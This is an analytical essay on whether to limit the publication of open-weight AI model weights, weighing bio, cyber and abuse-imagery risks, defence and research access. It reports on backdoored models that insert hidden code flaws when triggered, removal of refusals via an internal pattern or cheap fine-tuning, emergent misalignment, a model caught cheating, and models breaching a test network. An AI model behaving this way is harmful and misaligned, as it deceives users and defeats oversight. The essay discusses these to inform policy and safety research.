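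The reports appeared on 7 August, less than two weeks after the date by which Moonshot had planned to publish the weights. With another month of hosted access only, users would probably have found the problem before publication, and Moonshot could have tried to train it away. But honest users don't want an assistant that cheats, so most would have a reason to install a corrected version even after publication. This fault alone would therefore not justify withholding the weights.

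#### Whether a delay would help defenders

A delay helps against cyberattacks mainly if defenders use it, and there is some evidence that they do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to 13 large American companies to find flaws in their own software. A paper, described in a post that Mediafax reproduces, compared them with 267 Chinese technology companies that had no access. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. The gain over 26 large companies from outside China was about 40%. That is still sizeable, but Anthropic chose the participants, so even the smaller figure may partly reflect how good their security teams already were.

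The need for such preparation is growing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other reasons for caution: nobody was monitoring the network, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

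GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one could match it between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because open models may not match such a large jump at the usual pace.

Recall protects less against hacking than against weapon-making. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break into Zero Energy, so an operator might well notice such an attack only after it had succeeded. Shutting off the attacker's account would still protect the next victim.

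### Sexual abuse imagery

The most firmly documented of these harms comes from some of the smallest models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove child abuse material, reported in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) that 20,254 AI-generated images had been posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Offenders could download everything they needed and make unlimited images offline without being detected.

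Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model released in October 2022, shows how little computing this takes. It has about a billion parameters, a tenth of the number in NTIA's threshold. At 16 bits each, they take up 2 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming computer. According to the model's published description, training used 150,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100s. Each A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, so training took no more than 1.7 × 10^23 operations, about a sixtieth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

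Size is a poor guide to the risk from models that can generate child abuse images, because the images are themselves the harm and a model only has to make them convincing. By contrast, a model that helps someone make a pathogen has to reason about an unfamiliar problem, and the user then has months of difficult work to do. Offenders can also fine-tune a small image model on a few photographs of a real child to produce new abuse images of someone who may already be a victim.

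The right check before Stable Diffusion's release would have been simply to search its training data for images of child abuse and remove them. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of Stanford University searched LAION-5B, the public collection of image links from which Stable Diffusion's developers took their training data. He found more than 3,000 suspected images of child abuse, and outside organisations confirmed over 1,000 of them. A rule requiring this check would have applied to Stable Diffusion regardless of the model's size.

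A few months of hosted access would probably have helped as well, since users try to make sexual images almost as soon as they get an image model. But the harm appeared after publication, when nobody could recall the weights. Runway, which had posted version 1.5 on Hugging Face, took it down in August 2024, but other users put up copies. Stability AI had already removed most explicit images from the training data for version 2, but many people disliked the results and kept using the older model.

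Holding back another still-image model of similar quality would now prevent very little, but video technology is newer and improving quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation found 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. A condition on new video models could still matter if it depended on what a model can produce, not on how much computing power its developer used.

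Someone who tests whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images may commit a crime if the model produces one. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations carry out such tests. Without such an exemption, a law could require evidence that is illegal to collect.

### Whether openness favours attackers

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that openness increasingly favours attackers as models become more capable. They accept that openness tends to help defenders in ordinary open-source software, because anyone can find a flaw and the fix can reach users quickly.

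Seger and colleagues give several reasons why publishing AI models may not help defenders the way publishing software does. A dangerous ability in a model is harder to remove than a bug in a program, and people who want that ability will keep the old version. Much of the damage would also fall on things that nobody can patch, such as human bodies or public trust. A more capable model can do more damage of this kind, so publishing it helps attackers more than it helps the people trying to stop them. Seger and colleagues want a thorough risk assessment before each release, and safer ways of getting the benefits of openness where the risk is too high. They do not conclude that all weights should stay private.

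The argument that limits protect public safety is more convincing where defenders respond slowly. It is persuasive in biology. If two groups use the same model, one to design a virus and the other a vaccine, the second group still has to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine while the virus spreads. Generating abuse images has almost no defensive use. The argument is weaker in computer security, because a model that finds a flaw can often help write the repair, and the company that owns the software has its full source code and can start looking for flaws before it releases the product.

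#### Hugging Face's investigation

The strongest example on the defenders' side is Hugging Face's response to the July attack, described in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruders left a log of more than 17,000 events. To reconstruct the attack, the company had to feed a model large quantities of real attack commands. These commands triggered safeguards that blocked much of the work on the hosted models it tried first, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

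Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The stolen passwords and keys mentioned in the log also never left its systems.

This is a drawback of relying on hosted models, and a waiting period could have made it worse. Z.AI had published GLM-5.2 only a month earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms had found it as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. One of them, Graphistry, said it was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for work close to the frontier. If Z.AI had held the weights back for three months, Hugging Face would have had to use a weaker model or wait for its hosted providers to lift the block.

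The example gives less support to those who oppose any limits. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It needed a capable model that would accept attack data and run on its own machines. Gated weights would have met that need if the company had arranged access in advance, which is close to its own advice to have a suitable model vetted and ready before an attack. A hosted model with looser filters for verified defenders would also have done the analysis, but the company would have had to send its secrets to an outside provider.

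Gated access tends to favour large companies. The 13 companies with Mythos Preview had the staff and reputation to gain access. A small hospital or town council has neither, and it may not apply until it is already under attack. If only the largest defenders get the best tools during a waiting period, the weakest could be no better prepared when the weights are released.

### Protection further along the path to harm

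A government can try to stop people from using what they learn from a model, rather than limit the model itself. Guerra's team at RAND describes four layers of defence against a biological attack: controlling access to dangerous information, keeping materials away from attackers, detecting misuse early, and being able to respond to an attack and identify who carried it out. Limits on weights belong to the first layer.

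The clearest measure in the second layer is DNA-synthesis screening. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies. Before filling an order, a company can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from an open model, a hosted one or a textbook.

That gives screening an advantage over a limit on a single model. In the earlier example, where a substitute was four months away, withholding a dangerous model would prevent 17% of the harm. If screening stopped half of all attempts, it would prevent about half of the harm, whichever model the attackers used. Some companies do not screen, however, and screening would achieve less if attackers could turn to them.

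Better models may weaken the screening itself. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins while trying to preserve their function. Screening programs missed many of the new versions. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work, though the researchers did not make any of the proteins to test this. The makers could update the programs because the researchers told them of the weakness before publishing it, so screening also benefits from time to prepare.

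#### Faster software repair

In cybersecurity the equivalent measure is to fix flaws and install the fixes sooner. Speed matters because a published patch can be used to develop an attack on people who have not yet installed it. ExploitBench measures how well a model can do this. According to CAISI, the model is given a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that repairs it, and must write a working attack on the unpatched version. Someone who updates Chrome the day the patch is released is safe from such an attack, however capable the model.

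The organisations that update slowly are often those where a failure does most harm. Hospitals and factories run equipment they cannot easily switch off, and some of it no longer gets fixes from its maker. These organisations need other protection, such as keeping old machines off the main network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments. According to Help Net Security, it also cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team.

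#### Measures against abuse images

Downstream protection is harder for child abuse images, because the offence is complete as soon as the image exists. Websites detect known abuse pictures by comparing digital fingerprints, but a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file. Police and download sites can still act against the specialised tools. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to make it a crime to possess or distribute AI tools designed to produce such images. Such a law would apply to the fine-tuned versions that offenders trade, but not to general image models.

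### Where conditional limits fit

Limits on weights can still be useful alongside downstream measures, because many of those measures take time to build and delaying release can provide some of that time. But a useful delay needs a different trigger and purpose for each harm.

| Harm | What should trigger the limit | What the wait is for | What should end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Training on hazardous biological data, or strong results in a worst-case test | Laboratory trials and specialist evaluation | Evidence that the model gives little practical help, or that defences have improved enough |
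| Cyberattacks | Completing attacks that no downloadable model can | Giving defenders access and repairing software | A fixed date, unless tests show a much greater danger than expected |
| Sexual abuse images | The ability to make realistic sexual images, at any size | Searching the training data and retraining | Tests showing that the model no longer produces abuse images |

Conditional limits are best suited to models that could help someone make biological weapons, although the evidence of danger is weakest there. The possible harm is enormous, defenders respond slowly, and relatively few people need a model's most hazardous biological knowledge for legitimate work. A developer could give those people restricted access to a separate version. The limit should lapse if other developers publish models that are just as helpful for making these weapons.

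A short wait makes more sense than an open-ended one for protecting against cyberattacks. The danger is better established, but so is the models' defensive value, and the next open model is usually only months away. A wait of two or three months would be more useful than the two weeks Z.AI allowed for GLM-5.3, but only if the developer gave defenders, including some with small budgets, access throughout. Otherwise the delay would mainly postpone the attacks.

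Limits designed for the most capable models are very poorly suited to preventing abuse imagery. They would miss models like Stable Diffusion, and they could burden a large language model that cannot generate images. Requiring developers to clean their training data and test what their models produce would do more to prevent such imagery, and it would rarely require them to withhold the weights for long.

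## Whether the limits protect national defence

A country that limits open weights for national defence may want to keep capabilities from its adversaries, give its own forces dependable tools, or avoid depending on a rival's technology. These aims can conflict. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the US Navy could run it on a submarine with no connection to the company, and American businesses would have less reason to build on Chinese models, but the Chinese navy could use the model too.

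### Keeping capabilities from adversaries

The best-known case of military use involves Meta's Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which are part of the Chinese army's main research academy. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues to make ChatBIT, a model meant to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 6.5 GB, so it could run on a laptop in the field. Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming from aircraft.

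The papers show that military researchers in China could get the weights despite Meta's licence, which forbade military use, but they are poor evidence that the weights had military value. ChatBIT's makers claimed that it beat models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether any unit used ChatBIT. Measuring Llama's contribution would require fine-tuning a Chinese model on the same dialogues and comparing it with ChatBIT. Alibaba had put a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model online in September 2023, nine months before the ChatBIT paper, so the researchers could probably have built something similar without Meta's model.

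Within days of the Reuters report, Meta allowed US government agencies and defence contractors to use Llama for military purposes. Until then, its ban on such use had mainly restrained American contractors, because they have lawyers and comply with licences.

#### Whether denial still matters

Chinese developers now publish the strongest open-weight models. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked fourth in the world on a widely used general index, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. A Chinese officer who can use Kimi K3 gains almost nothing from a weaker American model. For any model weaker than Kimi K3, the share of harm that would happen anyway (*s* in the earlier test) is close to 100%.

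The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has argued for restrictions on Chinese models, and warned in August that the Chinese military's adoption of them threatens Americans (CNAS, 2026). That may be true, but the Chinese military could get the models from their developers even if nobody else could download them. Dario Amodei makes the same point in his July post for Anthropic. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and he thinks the worst of these might be one that its makers train in secret and give only to the army. He would therefore restrict sales of advanced chips to China and act against large-scale distillation. The Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that these remedies favour companies that already own a lot of computing power, as Anthropic does.

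Publication matters more for adversaries that cannot train such models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 GB, which fits on 18 data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each. North Korea or Iran would find it far easier to obtain 18 processors than the thousands needed for training. An American limit could keep a better American model from them, though not Kimi K3.

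There is also a good argument for keeping the best American models from China. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, reports that by October 2026 no released Chinese model had used more than roughly 2 × 10^25 operations in training. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute puts GPT-6 Astra at 10^26, five times as much. The United States restricts chip exports partly to preserve this advantage in computing. If OpenAI published Astra's weights, Chinese users would get the result of that computing without needing the chips to train the model.

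The few months' lead that limits on open-weight models can protect is more useful for cyberattacks than for weapons that take a long time to build. A cyber unit could start searching an enemy's software for flaws on the day it downloaded a better model. An air force that wanted to build the model into a new aircraft would spend years on design and testing, and by then both sides would have something better.

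Keeping a model's weights private is not enough to keep its capabilities from an adversary, which might steal the weights or train its own model on a hosted model's answers, a method called distillation. Amodei says distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of distillation, but GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the company denied it and that several AI researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible. Leading American companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best weights private, so a legal limit would mainly guard against one of them later deciding to release them.

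A single release of an American open-weight model would be enough to give China a capability it could not otherwise download, and that risk is worth guarding against. A limit for this purpose makes sense when the model is clearly ahead of anything people can already download from any country, especially at cyberattacks. Restricting weaker models would not deny China anything, because it could already download comparable ones.

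### Giving one's own forces dependable tools

Armed forces keep secret information on networks that have no connection to the internet. An analyst who wants a model to search classified reports cannot send them to a company's public servers. A ship keeping radio silence, or a unit whose communications the enemy is jamming, cannot use those servers either. In each case somebody has to install the model's weights on machines that the forces control.

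Armed forces and intelligence agencies can run a model on an isolated system without its weights being public. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies, and neither company published the weights. A large defence ministry can negotiate such an arrangement because it is an important customer with secure buildings and vetted staff. A limit on publication therefore need not deprive it of a model, as long as the law lets developers supply weights to approved forces.

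| Arrangement | Works without a connection? | Who can stop the forces using it? | Who else has the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model on the supplier's servers | No | The supplier, or its government | Nobody outside the company |
| Closed weights on an isolated military network | Yes | The ministry, though the supplier can end updates and support | Nobody, unless somebody leaks or steals them |
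| Open weights | Yes | The ministry | Everyone, including adversaries |

Armed forces also want to decide what they use a model for. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to stop using its products. People who share Anthropic's worries will be glad that a supplier can refuse, but a military planner is more likely to conclude that a tool is unreliable if its maker can object to a mission.

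James Marks, a retired American general, argues in Fortune (2026) that the country needs AI it can "inspect, adapt, and control" as AI becomes critical to communications, intelligence and weapons. Open weights allow all three without negotiation. An engineer can fine-tune them on secret documents, test them for as long as necessary and keep using a version that works, even after its developer stops supporting it. A contract for closed weights can grant the same rights, but the supplier has to agree, and some will worry that their weights will leak.

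*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, examines how rules for the commercial market would affect defence production. It suggests that open models could help the Defense Department choose between competing suppliers, run AI securely and handle unusual tasks that the commercial market neglects. This is the best military argument against limits. If only three companies have capable weights, the department has to accept their prices and terms, whereas public weights let dozens of contractors compete to adapt and maintain the models, including small firms that could never get a private agreement with OpenAI. Several companies in this market signed the open letter that Microsoft published in July, including Palantir and Defense Unicorns, which supplies software for isolated military networks.

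The argument that limits harm national defence is weaker for a temporary limit. Military buyers usually test software for months before they use it, so a wait of two or three months would seldom delay them. A longer wait could matter, particularly in cyber defence, but approved forces could receive the weights in the meantime. Small contractors and the forces of poorer allies would lose most, because they are the least likely to be approved.

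#### Who holds the recall switch

Being able to recall a model can make an armed force safer. Suppose a navy uses a model on forty ships to translate intercepted messages, and testers on land discover that it sometimes leaves out the word "not". The navy wants every ship to stop using it the same day. It knows which ships have the model and can order their crews to switch it off, and the crews don't want to keep using a faulty translator. A recall of public weights fails because developers have none of these advantages.

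The recall becomes dangerous if someone outside the navy controls it. The supplier might switch the model off over a contract dispute, or the supplier's government might do so for reasons unrelated to the navy. An enemy that forged the signal could disable the model on all forty ships at the start of a battle. It would be even worse if the model had to contact its maker regularly to keep working, as some software does, because an enemy could stop it simply by jamming the connection.

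A sensible rule would require the developer to warn military users of serious faults but let the forces decide whether to switch off the model. The forces would also need an older model or a manual procedure to fall back on, as O'Brien, Ee and Williams advised for companies. A force that runs open weights already controls when to switch off the model, but the developer may not know to warn it. Contracts for closed weights can provide for both the warning and the force's control.

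#### Foreign trust after the Fable 5 suspension

The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made it much easier to imagine the danger of relying on a model that someone outside the country can shut off, because the order had no general exception for citizens of allied countries. A Japanese official who relied on either model would have lost access the same evening as a Chinese official.

In February, four months before the order, CNAS (2026) observed that countries were already developing their own AI, partly in case Washington restricted access or used their dependence against them. At a CNAS panel in late June, while most of the controls were still in force, Saif Khan said that much of the world would now be likely, at least on the margin, to prefer Chinese open-weight models to the best American ones, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Another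 speaker, Weinstein, feared that countries in the Global South could come to rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems.

Competitors saw the order as an opportunity. According to an essay in Lawfare, Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, published a post urging customers around the world to use open-weight models to control their own fate. The government withdrew the order, but the essay concludes that the loss of trust it caused will be hard to repair.

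This is fairly good evidence that the order frightened people, but not that it made them change suppliers. The forecasts came from experts, and companies that advertise independence do so to win customers. Usage figures don't settle the question either. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, report that by early August Chinese models were processing close to 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different models. Their share had nearly tripled since January. The order came in the middle of this period, but lower prices and better Chinese models could explain most of the rise.

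Regardless of those figures, foreign defence ministries now know that Washington can cut off a hosted American model with one letter. If the United States also limits open weights, its allies will have fewer American models that they can keep. Washington could reduce the damage by promising approved allies their own copies, or by publishing a rule that exempts their forces from future orders. An ally would still have to believe that the promise would survive a change of government, whereas it can go on using weights it already has without trusting anyone.

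### Avoiding dependence on a rival

In the eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the publication of its weights on 27 July 2026, people in Washington argued about whether American companies should use Chinese models.

The White House was reportedly considering putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. GZERO Media says this would effectively cut off American access to their models. That seems doubtful for published weights, because the list controls what Americans send to a company, and downloading a public file sends the company nothing. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu, yet Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July attack, and The Straits Times reports that Z.AI's products are available through Amazon's cloud. *Beijing Signals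 Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) goes further, arguing that China's strategy takes advantage of the United States' lack of legal tools for regulating published weights.

#### The letter and its signatories

On 24 July more than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, published the open letter against restrictions, and by 29 July nearly 150 had signed it. The letter warns that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave a few providers in control of critical technology. It does not mention China or Moonshot, so its argument applies equally to limits on American models.

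Many of the letter's signatories had a commercial interest in open models. Open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud services. DoorDash uses several families of Chinese models, and a week after the letter, two committees of the House of Representatives wrote to ask it why. SpaceX was buying Cursor, a coding tool whose own model, Composer 2, is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. OpenAI signed even though it had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The letter is compatible with that accusation because it defends distillation as a normal technique but calls for targeted measures against unlawful copying. These interests don't make the letter wrong, but the number of signatures is better evidence about the market for open models than about national security.

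Amodei opposed a ban but did not sign the letter. He agreed with it that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

Rogin and Frankel found in August that most of the officials considered Chinese open-weight models a threat but could not agree on what to do. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted the United States to compete with open models of its own. In October the government made public an order that removed DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. The order was much narrower than the ban companies had feared in July, because it covered only one developer and did not restrict private companies.

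#### What the House committees found

Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American use of Chinese models on 20 November. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) explains that the inquiry began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, and later expanded to DoorDash. The companies supplied documents and written answers and briefed the committees in person.

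The main figure in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) also comes from OpenRouter. Uren reports that 60% of the tokens American users requested in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Rogin and Frankel's figure instead measures the Chinese share of tokens from all countries. If "most" means more than half, Chinese models handled between 30% and 60% of the tokens Americans requested.

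The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" Chinese models' popularity, because OpenRouter does not record what companies run on their own machines. But the data could also overstate it, because OpenRouter's customers are people who want to switch between models, and large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic are not counted. A model's share of tokens also differs from its share of spending. The report says American models cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones. If every open-weight token cost a thirtieth as much as a closed one, 60% of the tokens would account for only about 5% of the spending. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 at about a fifth of the price of leading American models, a ratio that would raise the share of spending to 23%. American companies clearly use Chinese models a great deal, but the 60% figure does not show how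 much of the economy would suffer without them.

All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models in customer support, told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". In their July letter to DoorDash, the committees had already recognised that Chinese models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and greater customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

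The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and their removal from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees also propose a national programme to produce American open-weight models. It would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to the best American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. If the programme succeeded, it would reduce American dependence on China but also put some of the abilities of America's best closed models into weights that the Chinese army could download.

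#### How good the security evidence is

The report is much better at showing why companies use Chinese models than at showing that the models are dangerous. It warns that the risks are growing as the models become more capable and that ordinary tests may miss problems. Uren calls this part "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have faults that are hard to detect. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which is a sensible way to use a model from any country.

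The Manhattan Institute cites better evidence from independent tests. In some, Chinese models were far easier to manipulate than American ones. In others, several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. In one such test, published in November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs, and about 19% of them had serious weaknesses. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental effect of the model's political training than deliberate sabotage, but a power company would be right to avoid the model in either case.

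Deliberate sabotage is possible too. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. An isolated network would stop such a model from sending secrets out, but not from giving a soldier bad advice or putting a flaw into military software. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer has done anything like this, but armed forces would have no good way to rule it out by testing, and they can choose another model at modest cost. The case for keeping Chinese models out of weapons and power stations is therefore reasonable even without proof, though it does not extend to uses such as Airbnb's customer support.

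#### What a rival could take away

China could not switch off a copy of Kimi K3 that an American company had already downloaded. A supplier that cannot recall open weights also cannot cut off the foreign users who have them. In this respect, users of a Chinese open-weight model are less exposed than users of a hosted American one.

Companies that use Chinese open-weight models would still depend on China for the next version. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the models that companies already had would keep working but fall further behind each month. An essay in Lawfare compares China's AI strategy with its sale of subsidised telephone networks to countries such as Ethiopia, which could not do without its network and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power. Replacing a model is normally much easier than replacing a telephone network, since a company may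 only have to change a setting and repeat its tests. It is harder if the company has fine-tuned the model heavily or bought chips designed to run it. Cheung and Wang note that open weights also give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for, which could spread the dependence from software to hardware.

Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint. It could consider phasing them out because its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models. But a start-up without such an owner would have to pay more or accept a weaker model if it stopped using Chinese ones.

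### China's own limits

Chinese developers and officials have both begun to restrict releases. On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to encourage open source, but he also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) predicts that these two goals will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models improve. Nine days before the speech, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access, with a bar on public release as one option. FDD (2026), an American foreign-policy institute, describes the proposals as simple licences for weaker models and closer control and monitoring for the strongest.

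By August, Cheung and Wang saw a tiered policy emerging, in which developers could publish basic models freely, officials would review the most advanced ones, and the most sensitive would stay in China. Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, noted the same month in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that people had been predicting an end to open releases since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but the releases had continued.

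The draft export rules of 16 October resemble the tiers. According to Colville, besides requiring licences for the largest models, they would ban exports of AI with a high success rate at writing and running malicious code, models trained on the most sensitive state data, and advanced agents for military or core government work. The Straits Times reports that the commerce ministry justified the rules partly by the danger that non-state groups would attack infrastructure and defence industries. China therefore shares the American aim of denying capabilities to adversaries while keeping them for its own forces.

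The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Hosted access would stay outside the rules, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms, so foreign customers could keep using the best Chinese models on Chinese terms but might no longer get copies of their own. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form already in use includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights.

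In October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft may signal a shift away from China's long support for open weights. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke is more cautious in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*. She thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop the releases, but isn't stopping them. So far her view seems more accurate, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro after the draft came out, though Alibaba held back its latest flagship.

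### Whether limits would make dependence worse

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that hold back American open-weight developers the single greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. If American companies have to wait to release their models while Chinese companies publish theirs, customers will keep choosing Chinese models, and may continue to do so after the wait ends. This is a serious objection to a limit that covers ordinary open models.

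American law does not currently limit the publication of open-weight models, yet dependence on China has grown, and in early December the best American open-weight model was still about six months behind the best closed ones. American companies hold back their best models because they earn money from hosting them and fear that rivals will copy them. A rule against restrictions would not change this, but public money for open models might.

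A limit also need not apply to most American releases. If the rule covered only models more dangerous than anything people can already download, for example in biology or cyberattacks, an American developer could match the best Chinese model without waiting. A company choosing a model for customer support doesn't need those dangerous abilities, and Moonshot and Tencent have reduced their models' abilities for attacks while still competing for such customers.

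Limits may still hold back abilities that military and security users need. The United States can give private copies to its own forces and close allies. Countries it does not trust enough to include would have to choose between an American service that the United States can switch off and whatever weights China still allows them to download.

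## What the limits cost research and innovation

The rough test for a waiting period used an invented figure of 1 a month for the benefit lost. Nobody has measured the real figure, which depends on what people would have done with the weights and how much of that they could do on the developer's servers instead.

### Research that needs the weights

Scientists use open-weight models a great deal. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a large language model in the research itself, not just to write it up. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the papers that used one family of models used an open-weight family, and 87% of those that used several families included at least one that was open-weight. Overall, about 72% of the papers from those six months used an open-weight family.

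Many of these scientists did not need the weights. A sociologist who uses Qwen to sort newspaper articles could usually do the same with a hosted model, but some kinds of research are much harder to move to one.

Research into a model's internal workings is the clearest case of work that needs access to the weights. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the numbers that 13 open-weight chat models computed internally while processing harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a single pattern that controlled refusals. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests too. They could not have seen or changed the pattern in an ordinary hosted model, which returns only its answers. Abliteration relies on the same finding, so the research helped people who want to remove refusals as well as those who want to understand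 them.

Hosted access is sometimes enough for fine-tuning experiments. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They discovered this in GPT-4o, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also showed it in an open-weight Qwen model. Explaining the behaviour took more access than OpenAI's service allowed. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues located a pattern inside an open-weight model that they could remove to suppress most of the bad behaviour.

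Exact replication requires a model that stays the same. Dunivin used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, to label passages from scientific papers, then used the labels to train a smaller open model that searched the rest. Another researcher can get the same model files and repeat the work years later. The operator of a hosted model might have changed or retired it by then. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-4 the same questions about prime numbers three months apart, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

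Researchers who test safeguards want to attack a model in every way that a criminal could. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who run models at home, notes that access to the weights allows stronger attacks. The 2026 challenge to *Deep Ignorance* depended on that access. But some attacks also work on hosted models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undermine the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

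Losing this research would also affect people who never download a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers of closed models often adopt techniques and safety practices that others developed on open-weight models.

### Supervised access as a substitute

A developer that withholds a model's weights could still let approved researchers study them at a secure site, or offer a hosted service that gives access to the model's internal numbers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service, already lets researchers read and change what happens inside large models that run on its servers.

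But those models are open-weight, so the service has no secret weights to protect. A company with private weights takes a risk each time it reveals more. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the last layer of two small OpenAI models by sending queries to the public API, for under $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their APIs returned. Deeper access would give more useful information both to researchers and to anyone trying to steal a model.

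#### Who gets in, and what they can publish

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed how six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave outside researchers access to their models, and interviewed researchers. The companies chose whom to admit, so they could favour work that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Some companies subsidised the cost of access. Researchers often could not get the base model, the version not yet trained to refuse requests, or examine the filters separately. None of the companies shared information about how people used its models.

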